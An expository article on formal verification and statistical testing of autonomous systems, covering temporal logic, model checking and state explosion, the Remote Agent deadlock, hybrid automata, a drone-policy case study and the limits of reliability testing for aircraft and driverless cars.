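# Verifying the decisions of autonomous systems when their behaviour cannot be listed in advance

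## What verification means and what autonomy adds

Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Engineers verify computer chips, aircraft software, railway signals and cryptographic protocols. They usually either describe everything the system could do and check all of it, or test a sample of its behaviour large and varied enough to represent the rest.

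Both ways become harder with an autonomous system, meaning one that decides for itself what to do and when, without step-by-step human instruction. Driverless cars, unmanned aircraft, satellites and rescue robots are autonomous to varying degrees, and so are some programs with no physical body, such as trading software. Because these systems choose their actions in surroundings that their designers could not fully foresee, nobody can list those actions beforehand or be sure that a sample of them is representative. One response is to verify the part of the system that makes the decisions, rather than everything the system might do.

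### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification is the right one. Engineers keep the two apart because a system can meet its specification and still be the wrong system. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* records that the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed the difference as two questions in 1984: "am I building the right product?" for validation and "am I building the product right?" for verification. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* makes the same distinction. Verification shows that a product complies with each "shall" statement in its requirements, while validation shows that it accomplishes its purpose in the environment where people will use it.

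NASA cites the Mars Polar Lander as an example of the gap. The mission failed partly because the software requirements did not cover a premature engine shutoff caused by vibrations during landing. Checking the code against those requirements, however thoroughly, would not have exposed the omission.

Verification in this broad sense includes ordinary testing. Formal verification is narrower and relies on mathematical proof or on an exhaustive search through the possible executions. Dennis and Fisher write in *Verifiable Autonomous Systems* that it either demonstrates that the system satisfies the specification or produces an example execution that violates it. Often the proof applies to a simplified model and not to the machine itself. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, a paper from a working group of the engineering society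 IEEE, point out that such a model has to preserve the features of the system that matter to the requirements. If it leaves one out, the machine can fail even though the proof is valid.

### States, runs and a level crossing

Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, defines a state as an assignment of values to variables, a snapshot of the system at one moment. A run is a sequence of states, each following from the one before. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat every run as infinite, repeating the last state forever if the program stops. A property is a set of runs, and a system has the property if all of its runs belong to the set.

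A system's environment is everything outside the part being designed. In *Real-Time Systems*, Olderog and Dierks describe a controller that reads its environment through sensors and changes it through actuators. They work through the example of a level crossing, where a road meets a railway. The train's position varies continuously, but the controller needs only three values for it: away, near or crossing. If the gate is either up or down, the crossing has 3 × 2 = 6 states.

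In this example, the controller lowers the gate when a train is near and raises it when the train is away, and only one thing changes at a time. The table lists every possible step from each state.

| Train | Gate | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| away | up | a train comes near |
| near | up | the gate comes down, or the train reaches the crossing first |
| near | down | the train enters the crossing |
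| crossing | down | the train leaves |
| away | down | the gate goes up, or another train comes near |
| crossing | up | (the forbidden state) |

Only one step leads to the forbidden state, and it occurs when a train reaches the crossing before the gate has closed. No controller can prevent this if the gate is too slow. In *The Railroad Crossing Problem*, Gurevich and Huggins (1998) require the maximum time the gate takes to close to be shorter than the minimum time a train takes to get from the sensor to the crossing. This is an environment assumption, a stated condition on sensors, actuators or surroundings on which a guarantee depends. It removes the dangerous step from the table, so the system can reach only the other five states.

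The controller's rule is a simple example of a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action or to probabilities over actions.

### "Always" and "eventually"

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the requirements on a program into two kinds that call for different proofs. Safety properties require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties require that something good eventually happens. At the crossing, safety means that a train is never on the road while the gate is up. Olderog and Dierks point out that a permanently closed gate is safe but of no use to the waiting cars and pedestrians. The specification therefore also needs a liveness property about the gate being open.

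Temporal logic turns such requirements into formulas. The version in widest use in computing is linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 and which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* explains, treats time as a sequence of separate moments. Its operator for "always" is G (some authors write □), and its operator for "eventually" is F (or ◇). The safety requirement becomes

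G(crossing → down),

which reads: at every moment, if a train is crossing, then the gate is down.

The liveness requirement drivers want is GF(up), "always eventually up", which means that at every moment the gate is up or will be up later. F(up), "eventually up", is too weak. The logic counts the present moment as part of the future, so a crossing that starts with its gate up satisfies F(up) even if the gate then comes down and stays down.

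The crossing in the table does not guarantee this. After each train leaves, another may come near before the gate has risen, and if that keeps happening the gate never opens again. In Olderog and Dierks's timed version, too, two trains can follow each other so closely that the gate has no time to open between them. A train that breaks down near the road would also keep the gate closed. GF(up) therefore needs its own assumptions: every train that comes near passes and leaves, and long enough gaps between trains keep occurring. Gurevich and Huggins require only that the gate be open "as much as possible".

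The two kinds of property also differ in the evidence that can refute them. A safety violation happens at a definite moment and nothing later can undo it. No finite observation refutes GF(up), because a gate that has been down for a week may still rise tomorrow. Alpern and Schneider turned this difference into exact definitions:

- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can bring the run back into P.
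- P is a liveness property if every finite stretch has at least one continuation that puts the whole run in P.

They then proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let S be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L be the set of all runs except those in S but outside P. The runs in both S and L are exactly the runs in P. L is a liveness property because, if some finite stretch had no continuation in L, removing all its continuations from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P. For example, "the gate stays down until the train has left" splits into a safety part (the gate does not rise before the train leaves) and a liveness part (the train does leave).

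A guarantee that something will "eventually" happen is weak in engineering because it sets no deadline. Olderog and Dierks give the example of a pedestrian light that must turn green between 10 and 15 seconds after someone presses the button. An observer with a stopwatch can detect any violation of that rule, so a requirement with a deadline counts as a safety property by the definitions above.

### Bounded does not mean small

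The crossing has a bounded behaviour set, which means that someone can fully describe its possible behaviours before the system runs. The set is infinite, because trains can arrive in endlessly many patterns and each pattern gives a different run. But a few rows of a table and a few assumptions about trains cover every run.

The number of states in a system is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. A railway with 100 such crossings has 6¹⁰⁰ joint states, about 6.5 × 10⁷⁷, which is too many for any computer to visit one at a time. This kind of growth limits model checking, the automatic check of a specification against every possible run of a model. But if the crossings do not affect one another, a proof about one of them holds for all of them.

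In the other direction, a system with infinitely many states can have a proof that fits in a paragraph. Lamport's 1977 example has two processes running side by side. A producer puts messages into a buffer that holds at most b of them, and a consumer takes messages out. In the simplest version, s counts the messages sent and r the messages received, so the buffer contains s − r. The producer waits whenever s − r = b, and the consumer waits whenever s − r = 0. The requirement is that the buffer never overflows and that the consumer never takes a message from an empty buffer, so that

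0 ≤ s − r ≤ b

at all times. The counters can grow forever, and the two processes can take their steps in an enormous number of different orders. Lamport's argument does not go through the orders at all. The inequality holds at the start, when both counters are zero. The producer adds a message only after finding room, and the consumer cannot take that room away in the meantime, since all it ever does is remove messages. The same reasoning covers the consumer, because the producer can only add to what is there. So no step by either process can break the inequality, and it holds forever.

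A formula that every step preserves in this way is an inductive invariant. Lamport remarks in his retrospective that most algorithms have infinitely many possible states, because limiting them to a finite set would only add distracting complications. He compares this to arithmetic, which schools teach with infinitely many integers because a finite set would be harder.

In both the crossing and the buffer, the system's rules and a few assumptions determine every step that could come next. Someone can write those rules down in advance and base a proof on them.

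### A system that chooses its own actions

Suppose a robot searches a collapsed building for survivors. Its designers give it a goal, and the robot picks its own route, sets itself subgoals (check this stairwell, get around that wall) and revises them as it discovers the layout. Leahy and colleagues describe autonomy as people telling the system what to achieve and the system deciding how. Such a system may include a planner, a program that puts together a sequence of actions on the spot.

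The robot's decision procedure is the part that uses its information and aims to select an action. (Logicians use the phrase differently, for an algorithm that settles a class of yes-or-no questions.) It may be a program whose every line the designers can read, and it may always return the same plan for the same inputs. But the designers cannot write a table like the one for the crossing, because its rows would have to cover every building, every arrangement of rubble, and the effect of every action on each. The robot will also meet what Leahy and colleagues call "unknown unknowns", features that nobody anticipated and so nobody could have put in a model. It also changes its surroundings as it moves through them.

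The statement "the robot does whatever its planner returns" gives an engineer almost nothing to check against a requirement about the building or the people in it, even though it is, in a sense, a complete description.

A system can be intelligent without being autonomous. A robot in an assembly plant may work alone and even intelligently, but Leahy and colleagues class it as automated because the plant strictly controls the conditions it can encounter, so engineers can predict all of its behaviour, including its decisions. Dennis and Fisher add a middle category of adaptive systems. Their example is a legged robot walking in a straight line over tarmac, ice and sand. It takes smaller, slower steps on the ice and lifts its legs higher on the sand, but they would call it autonomous only if it could also turn aside to examine an object of interest. They acknowledge that the boundary is often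 hard to draw and treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Bounded behaviour should be treated the same way. A delivery robot in a mapped warehouse is much more like the level crossing than a rescue robot is, even if both robots run identical software.

### Where the decisions sit

Many autonomous systems have a layered architecture in which one layer makes the important choices. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes three layers and how engineers gain confidence in each. The bottom layer is the hardware, such as sensors, actuators and propulsion, which engineers test in real environments. The middle layer is continuous control, such as an aircraft's autopilot, which they check with mathematical analysis and tests in simulation. Both methods are long established. The top layer makes the high-level decisions, and the paper proposes formal verification for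 it.

In an unmanned aircraft, the top layer might choose a destination and pass it to the autopilot, which can fly there without further help. The top layer acts again only to change the destination or to deal with a fault or other unexpected situation.

This division matters for proof because the top layer rarely works with raw measurements such as speed, position and temperature, which vary continuously and can combine in endless ways. Instead, the control layer can signal whether a quantity has reached a threshold, so the top layer's decisions depend on a set of discrete conditions, much as the crossing controller's decisions depend on three positions of a train. There may still be many combinations of these conditions, but logical methods can handle them.

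Fisher, Dennis and Webster acknowledge that some areas, including robotics, still use designs without a separate decision layer. A single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no obvious boundary between decision-making and the rest of the system.

### What, when and why

Fisher, Dennis and Webster write that engineers typically care about what ordinary software does and when it does it. For autonomous software, they often also need to know why it chose to do it. At the crossing, asking why the gate comes down adds nothing, because the reason, that a train is near, is already in the rule.

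The reason for the rescue robot's decision can change the verdict. Suppose the robot leaves a building after ten minutes and a survivor is still inside. A log of its movements answers the first two questions, but those movements could be identical under two different explanations. If the robot had searched every room and its sensors could not detect a person under the rubble, it chose sensibly on poor information and the sensors need attention. If it had a record of three unsearched rooms and left anyway, the fault is in the decision procedure.

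In this setting, "why" refers only to the information and aims inside the system from which the decision procedure derived the action. Engineers can explain why a system acted only if they can read that information and those aims. They can do this with a BDI agent, a program whose beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions are explicit data that determine its actions. Neural networks and complex control systems can also act autonomously, but Fisher, Dennis and Webster note that the reasons for these systems' actions are often quite opaque.

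## How model checking covers every behaviour and where it runs out

Checking the level crossing by eye takes a minute, and model checking does the same work automatically on far larger models. In 1981 Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson, working in the United States, and Joseph Sifakis, working in France, published the papers that founded the field. *Model Checking*, their lecture for the 2007 Turing Award, describes a method that takes a model of a design and a temporal-logic formula, and either confirms that the model satisfies the formula or produces a counterexample, a run that violates it.

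### Searching for a run that breaks the rule

The model is a transition system, which consists of a set of states, one or more starting states, and the possible steps between states. The table for the crossing already lists the states and steps, and away/up (train away, gate up) can serve as the starting state.

No program can check the crossing's infinitely many runs one by one. Model checkers instead use a result by Moshe Vardi and Pierre Wolper, which *Automated Channel Fault Analysis with Tofu* (2026) summarises. They showed that for every formula of linear temporal logic, there is a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the formula. A Büchi automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a run one moment at a time and accepts the run if the machine passes through a state marked "accepting" infinitely often. To check a property, the model checker builds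 the automaton for the property's negation, which accepts exactly the runs that violate the property.

The safety requirement at the crossing is G(crossing → down). Its negation is F(crossing and up), which means that at some moment a train is crossing while the gate is up. The automaton for the negation needs two states, "fine so far" and "violated". It starts in "fine so far" and moves to "violated", the only accepting state, when it reads crossing/up. It then stays there whatever happens next.

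The checker then combines the two machines by pairing each state of the crossing with a state of the automaton, which gives at most 6 × 2 = 12 pairs. The search starts from away/up with the automaton in "fine so far". The only step from there brings a train near. From near/up, either the gate comes down or the train reaches the road first, and in the second case the automaton moves to "violated". This is an accepting run, so the checker prints it as a counterexample: away/up, near/up, crossing/up.

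If we assume the gate is fast enough, the step from near/up to crossing/up disappears. The search then visits the other five states, each paired with "fine so far", and every further step leads back to a pair it has already visited. No accepting run exists, so the property holds. These five pairs and the six steps between them cover every pattern of trains, however long the crossing operates.

The same method works for liveness. The negation of GF(up) is FG(down), which means that from some moment on the gate stays down forever. The automaton for FG(down) can move at any moment from "waiting" to its accepting state, "down for good", and can remain there only while the gate is down. An infinite run through finitely many pairs has to repeat one, so the checker looks for a reachable loop that passes through an accepting state. It finds near/down, crossing/down, away/down and back to near/down.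 This loop describes an infinite run, so it refutes GF(up), which no finite observation can do.

### When the states multiply

*Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) gives the running time of this procedure as proportional to |M| × 2^|φ|, where |M| is the size of the model and |φ| is the length of the formula. Formulas are usually short, so the size of the model tends to be the bigger problem.

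The number of possible states in a model grows exponentially as engineers add components or variables, which is called state explosion. A system with n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ states: 1,024 for ten variables, about a billion for thirty, and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a hundred.

Robots that move around make the problem worse, because each has many possible positions. Ten robots that may share squares on a 10 by 10 grid have 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ joint positions. A computer checking a billion of them per second would need more than 3,000 years, and an eleventh robot would multiply that time by 100. Forbidding the robots to share squares still leaves about 6.3 × 10¹⁹ joint positions.

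Some methods shrink the search without losing accuracy. If the ten robots are interchangeable, symmetry reduction lets the checker record only how many stand on each square, which leaves about 4.3 × 10¹³ arrangements, or twelve hours' work at the same speed. Partial-order reduction applies when steps by different robots do not affect one another. Every order of those steps then leads to the same state, so the checker can often explore just one order of ten such steps instead of more than 3.6 million.

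Krishna and Trivedi (2015), in *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, list both techniques among those that made model checkers practical. Industry now uses these tools to check hardware circuits, communication protocols and device drivers. But neither technique helps much with robots that differ from one another and constantly interact.

### What the stronger remedies give up

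Symbolic model checking replaces lists of states with formulas. In a system with a hundred yes-or-no variables, the formula "x₁" describes every state in which the first variable is true, which is half of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible states. The checker starts with a formula for the initial states, computes a formula for everything the system can reach in one more step, and repeats until no new states appear. It usually stores the formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs of yes-or-no questions.

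Pecheur (2000) reports in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* that the symbolic checker SMV processed a model with 10⁵⁰ states in under a minute. The model, which described a plant for making spacecraft propellant from the Martian atmosphere, suited the method because every state lay within three steps of the start. On other models the diagrams can grow exponentially, and their size depends heavily on the order of the questions. Engineers therefore cannot tell from the number of states alone whether a symbolic check will finish.

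Bounded model checking looks only for counterexamples up to a chosen length k. It turns the question "can a violation occur within k steps?" into one large logical formula and gives it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. These solvers are often very fast, but finding no violation rules out only violations within k steps. With k = 1, even a crossing with a slow gate passes, because a train needs two steps to reach the road. With k = 4, the search covers every state of the crossing. For a large system, finding a k that covers every state can be as hard as the original problem.

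Abstraction refinement starts with a deliberately simplified model and adds detail only where the check requires it. The simplified model is an over-approximation: it allows every behaviour of the real system and possibly some that the system cannot produce. If no run of the model violates a requirement, no real run does either, but a violation in the model may be an artefact of the simplification.

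Suppose an engineer merges "near" and "crossing" into a single value, "present", and keeps the assumption about the fast gate. The checker now reports a possible violation, away/up followed by present/up, because "present" might mean that the train is on the road. It tries to replay this run in the detailed model and fails, since a train that has just arrived is only near. It then splits "present" back into two values, checks again and finds no violation. On a large system, the checker may never have to split most of the merged values, which leaves it fewer states to check. For a system with infinitely many states, however, it may keep finding false alarms and refining the model forever.

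### Remote Agent

In May 1999 a program called Remote Agent took control of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, the first time AI software had controlled an operational spacecraft. It had a planner that turned mission goals into sequences of tasks, an Executive that carried out the tasks, and a diagnosis system called Livingstone that detected faults and suggested recoveries. In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe two attempts to verify parts of the Executive, one in 1997 and one just after a failure in flight.

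The Executive ran many tasks at once, and two tasks could want incompatible things, such as the same camera on and off. Each task therefore had to lock the conditions it needed. A background program compared the locked conditions with the actual state of the spacecraft and stepped in when one of them failed. The researchers checked two requirements:

- A task releases all its locks before it ends.
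- Whenever a locked condition fails, every task that depends on it eventually stops.

They wrote a model of this mechanism for the model checker SPIN, which uses the automaton method described above. SPIN found five errors. One broke the rule about releasing locks, three broke the rule about stopping tasks, and one only made the program run some code twice. The Executive's programmers said they would probably not have found these errors otherwise.

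One error involved the background program, which slept when it had nothing to do. Before sleeping, it checked a counter for changes. If a change arrived after this check but before the program was asleep, it missed the signal and stayed asleep. The gap was so short that ordinary testing would rarely hit it, but a model checker tries every possible order of events.

The checks took between half a second and 20 seconds and explored at most 200,000 states. The team spent about 12 person-weeks reducing roughly 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model with a limited number of tasks, and only about a week on verification. They made most of the simplifications informally, without proving that the model preserved the program's errors. Every error they found in the model was also in the real code, but the model could have omitted others, so a clean result would not have proved the flight software correct.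 Pecheur similarly warns that a property that holds for a model with four components may fail with five.

On 17 May 1999 Remote Agent took over the spacecraft. By the next morning it had achieved 70% of its objectives, and then the Executive stopped. Two of its tasks were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The cause was the same kind of gap between a task's check and its going to sleep that SPIN had exposed in 1997, but in code written after that check by SPIN ended. More than 300 hours of system-level testing had not triggered the fault. Engineers identified it within the day, and Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives that Friday.

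Havelund and colleagues then tried to find the fault over a weekend without learning the answer from the flight team. One group read the source code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second group built a model from those lines, and the model checker found the deadlock that had occurred in flight. The test was not quite blind, because the researchers knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the Executive, and members of both groups recognised the pattern from 1997. The 1997 result is better evidence for the method, because it came before anyone knew that such an error could stop the spacecraft.

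These errors were in the system that carried out the plans, not in the decisions themselves, and the check would have given the same results even if the plans had been bad. Other NASA work came closer to checking the decisions by examining the models of the world that the planner and Livingstone used. According to Pecheur, researchers translated a small planner model of a robot by hand and found several flaws that testing had missed. In *Towards Automatic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Simmons, Pecheur and Srinivasan automated the translation for Livingstone. They found minor bugs in the Deep Space 1 models even after extensive conventional testing, and significant ones in less thoroughly tested models of mobile robots.

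A correct description does not guarantee a correct decision. Planning problems can be so hard that planners rely on shortcuts, and Pecheur points out that a planner may fail to find a plan even when one exists. To rule that out, the verifier would also have to model the planner's data structures, and their size would severely limit how many states the checker could cover. Simmons and colleagues also left out the interaction between the software and its environment, because they considered the environment poorly understood and very complex to model.

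### Adding continuous motion

The environment of a physical machine also changes continuously, and hybrid automata combine this change with discrete choices. In Krishna and Trivedi's survey, a hybrid automaton has a finite set of modes and some real-valued variables. In each mode, differential equations determine how the variables change. Conditions on the variables control when the automaton may switch modes, and a switch can give a variable a new value.

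In a hybrid model of the crossing, the sensor might be 400 metres from the road and the fastest train might travel at 40 metres per second. In the "lowering" mode, the gate falls from 90° to 0° at 10° per second. The gate closes in 9 seconds and the fastest train takes 10 to arrive, so the crossing is safe. The discrete model included the assumption that the gate was fast enough, but in the hybrid model this follows from the speeds, which an engineer can measure.

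The extra detail creates a limit that faster computers cannot remove. Krishna and Trivedi prove that reachability for hybrid automata is undecidable, meaning that no program can always work out whether an arbitrary hybrid automaton can reach a forbidden state. They show that hybrid automata can imitate a simple machine with two counters that is as powerful as any computer. A general method for deciding reachability would therefore also determine whether any given program eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved that no method can do that.

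Timed automata are one restricted class that is decidable. Every variable in a timed automaton is a clock, all clocks run at the same speed, and a switch can reset them to zero. Many clock readings allow the same future choices, so a checker can group the infinitely many readings into finitely many regions and search those. Initialised rectangular automata are another decidable class. They let each variable change at any rate between two bounds, provided that the variable is given a new value whenever those bounds change. A gate that reverses halfway down breaks this condition, because its angle keeps its value when the gate switches from falling to rising.

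These restrictions can be relaxed only a little. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) proved in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* that adding a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause, to timed automata makes the problem undecidable. A tool may still settle the case of a particular gate, because undecidability applies to the class as a whole.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, argue that hybrid model checking also scales badly as an autonomous system's decision logic becomes more complex. The most common tools accept only linear hybrid automata, whose conditions are lists of linear inequalities that must all hold. A decision that depends on richer logic has to become a chain of steps, each with its own mode, and the checker may split every mode further according to the values the variables could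 have on entry. Those values depend on what happened in earlier modes, so engineers usually cannot check one part of the system separately and reuse the result.

Modellers often respond by leaving out the decision logic and letting the automaton make any available choice at any time, which is another over-approximation. If the system is safe under arbitrary choices, it is safe whatever its decision procedure does. This is a strong result, but many systems are safe only because they choose well. If the model let the crossing's controller raise the gate at any time, the checker would report a gate rising in front of a train, although the real controller never does this. Dennis and colleagues call such results "false negatives", but most engineers would call them false alarms. Adding detail about trains and gates would not remove this one, because the model is missing the controller's rule.

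The opposite simplification models the decision logic exactly and the physical world crudely. Dennis and colleagues use it to model-check agent programs. Other researchers have applied model checking to plans written by language models and to learned policies, with probabilities attached to the policies' steps. The approach is easiest to follow when designers can write the policy out as a table.

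### Five model checkers and a drone

In *Verifying autonomous decision making against environment assumptions*, Dinh and Holvoet of KU Leuven in Belgium compared five model checkers on a policy that already ran on a real drone for inspecting pylons. The policy reads 16 variables, such as the state of the battery and the communication link, and selects from 17 actions, such as taking off or notifying the operator. The variables have 221,184 possible combinations of values, and the policy specifies what to do in each.

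The four requirements were that the drone must land only in predefined zones, must never fly without permission, must notify its operator of certain problems (including a low battery or a blocked path), and should eventually complete the inspection in normal circumstances.

Dinh and Holvoet considered it impossible to model the drone's surroundings in detail, so they began with no model of them. Every variable could take any value at the next moment, which meant that a drone on the ground could suddenly be in the air without having taken off. When a checker returned a counterexample of this kind, they added an assumption to exclude it, such as "the drone can change its location only while it is flying", and ran the check again. They repeated this until the property held. This produced a proof and an explicit list of the conditions on which it depends.

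They gave each checker 20 minutes per property on a desktop computer. They also tried a simplified policy with 64 combinations of values and 6 actions, to which only three of the requirements applied. The table shows the results with all the necessary assumptions in place.

| Model checker | Method | Simplified policy | Full policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProB | visits states individually | all 3 properties hold (2 to 31 seconds) | no result |
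| TLC | visits states individually | all 3 hold (1 to 1.4 seconds) | no result |
| SPIN | visits states individually | 1 of 3 holds (0.5 seconds), no result for the others | no result |
| Alloy | bounded, up to 50 steps | no violation found (under 0.6 seconds) | no violation of any of the 4 found (1 to 4 seconds) |
| NuSMV | symbolic | all 3 hold (about 0.01 seconds) | all 4 hold (under 0.6 seconds) |

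Dinh and Holvoet conclude that only Alloy and NuSMV could verify the full policy. NuSMV's result is stronger because it covers runs of any length, whereas Alloy could have missed a counterexample longer than 50 steps.

The researchers attribute the failures of ProB, TLC and SPIN to state explosion, but the number of possible steps between states is probably more important than the number of states. Before they added assumptions, any combination of values could follow any other, which gives 221,184², or about 49 billion, steps. The 221,184 states alone are not many for these tools, and SPIN had explored nearly as many in seconds for Remote Agent.

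The assumptions may have made checking harder. For SPIN, each check took the form "if the assumptions hold, then the property holds", so every new assumption made the formula longer, and the computation needed for model checking can grow exponentially with the formula's length. This would help explain why SPIN failed to prove two of the properties even for the policy with 64 combinations. Dinh and Holvoet caution against generalising from one case, and they do not claim that their models were the best possible for each tool.

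The assumptions also limit what the successful proofs guarantee about the drone. It cannot notify its operator over a dead radio link, so one assumption is that the link never fails completely. Every proof also depends on all 16 variables always being correct. If a faulty sensor reports a full battery when the battery is nearly empty, the policy will choose the actions it was proved to choose, and the drone may still crash.

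## What testing can show about a system that chooses its actions

A test runs the real machine, so it can expose faults that a model leaves out. Enough test flights would reveal a faulty battery sensor on the pylon-inspection drone, for example. But each test covers only one run. Statistics determines how much a limited number of runs can show about the others.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing on every trial, and no trial affects another. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers who have seen n clean trials can rule out any p so large that a clean record would have been unlikely. At the usual 95% confidence level, "unlikely" means a chance below 5%, so the limit is the p that solves

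(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the statisticians' rule of three, if a system completes n independent trials without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. That limit is about 1 in 100 after 300 trials and 1 in 1,000 after 3,000. A single failure during the tests raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

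The 95% means that a system worse than the limit would produce such a clean record less than one time in twenty, not that there is a 95% probability that the system is within the limit.

### Aircraft and cars

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied this kind of reasoning to systems such as aircraft controls. These systems traditionally have a target failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of 1 to 10 hours. For 10⁻⁹ per hour, the rule of three requires 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one machine. Butler and Finelli's main example uses a stricter target of 10⁻⁹ for a whole 10-hour mission. They calculate that one failure would take an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, to occur. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

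One possible shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last bug alone would take more than 300,000 years to appear.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Showing that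 simultaneous failures are rare enough would take as much testing as showing directly that the system is reliable enough.

Cars have a less demanding benchmark, because human drivers crash fairly often. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, uses the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, autonomous cars would have to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

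That figure is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human rate, Kalra and Paddock calculate that testers would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet, for an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement at 95% confidence. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same test for injuries would take only 161 million miles. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time.

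### What the calculation takes for granted

The rule of three assumes independent trials, an unchanging system, and tests drawn from the conditions in which people will use it. All three assumptions may fail for autonomous systems.

Ten cars with identical software that pass the same roadworks on the same afternoon count as closer to one independent trial than ten. If trials come in groups of m that always succeed or fail together, n trials count as only n/m independent ones. With no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate then rises from about 3/n to about 3m/n. Repeating a scenario can still be useful. Pecheur notes that the parts of an autonomous controller can interact in a different order each time, so one successful run does not guarantee that the next run of the same scenario will succeed.

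Software updates change the system. If a version of a car's software covers 10 million miles without a death before it is replaced, those miles support an upper limit of 30 deaths per 100 million miles, which is nearly 28 times the human rate. Developers can add up the miles from all versions only if they assume each new version is at least as safe as the last. A system that learns while in use may change between trials. Leahy and colleagues suggest that such a system might eventually rerun its own tests and update its own verification, but they add that someone would then have to verify the part that does this.

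Rare situations limit what even a huge number of tests can prove. Suppose a fraction q of real driving happens in conditions that the tests could not have included. The cars might fail every time in those conditions, so the upper limit on the overall failure rate is roughly 3/n + q. If q is one mile in a million, that limit cannot fall below 100 failures per 100 million miles, however long the tests continue. Engineers usually cannot measure q, because it includes situations that nobody has thought of.

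An autonomous system's actions affect the situations it faces next. Other drivers cut in more often in front of a car that leaves a large gap than in front of one that follows closely, so recordings of the second car would be a poor test of the first. Testers can allow for some of this by treating a whole journey as one trial, though this gives them fewer trials. They still cannot draw a fair sample of journeys in advance, because the journeys depend partly on the decision procedure under test.

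Collecting data from real use exposes people to a system before it has been verified. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a requirement for fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this requirement takes 3 million hours without an accident, and they point out that people would share the road with the unverified system throughout.

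### What simulation can recover

Simulation lets testers run many trials quickly without putting anyone in danger. Butler and Finelli give a formula for the average time until the first failure:

test time ≈ (time per test × inputs per mission) / (allowed probability of failure per mission).

The 1.14 million years above is for a flight controller that receives ten inputs per second and is tested at normal speed. A system that receives one input a day would need only 1.32 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. Butler and Finelli thought this of little use, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input and rarely count as real-time systems. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues more optimistically that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

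The formula also makes testing look more feasible for an autonomous system's high-level decisions than for its steering. A planner that makes one decision an hour would need 31.7 years of tests at a tenth of a second each, which a thousand computers could finish in under two weeks. This assumes that the planner works that fast and that a program can distinguish good decisions from bad ones.

Simulated journeys without failures show how the system performs in the simulator, which may differ from how it performs on real roads. The real failure rate can be as high as the simulated failure rate plus the rate at which simulation and reality disagree about the outcome. If they disagree on one journey in 10,000, even a billion failure-free simulated journeys cannot bring the upper limit on the real failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Testers can estimate the rate of disagreement by repeating some simulated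 journeys on real roads, but the rule of three applies to those repetitions too.

Some simulations start from real events. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is good evidence that the software avoids many deadly human mistakes. But a collection of human crashes is unlikely to include mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

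Testers can also concentrate on rare dangers. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van on one trip in 100,000, and the car hits the child one time in 100. Random trips would produce one such crash in 10 million. If testers simulate only this scene, 1,000 runs produce about ten crashes. They then multiply the crash rate by the frequency of the scene:

1/100 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 million.

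This is a simple case of importance sampling, which tests rare conditions more often than they occur and then corrects the estimate for the difference. Ordinary random testing would need about 100 million trips to produce the same ten crashes. But the estimate depends on an accurate figure for how often children run out, and it covers only the scenes that testers thought to include.

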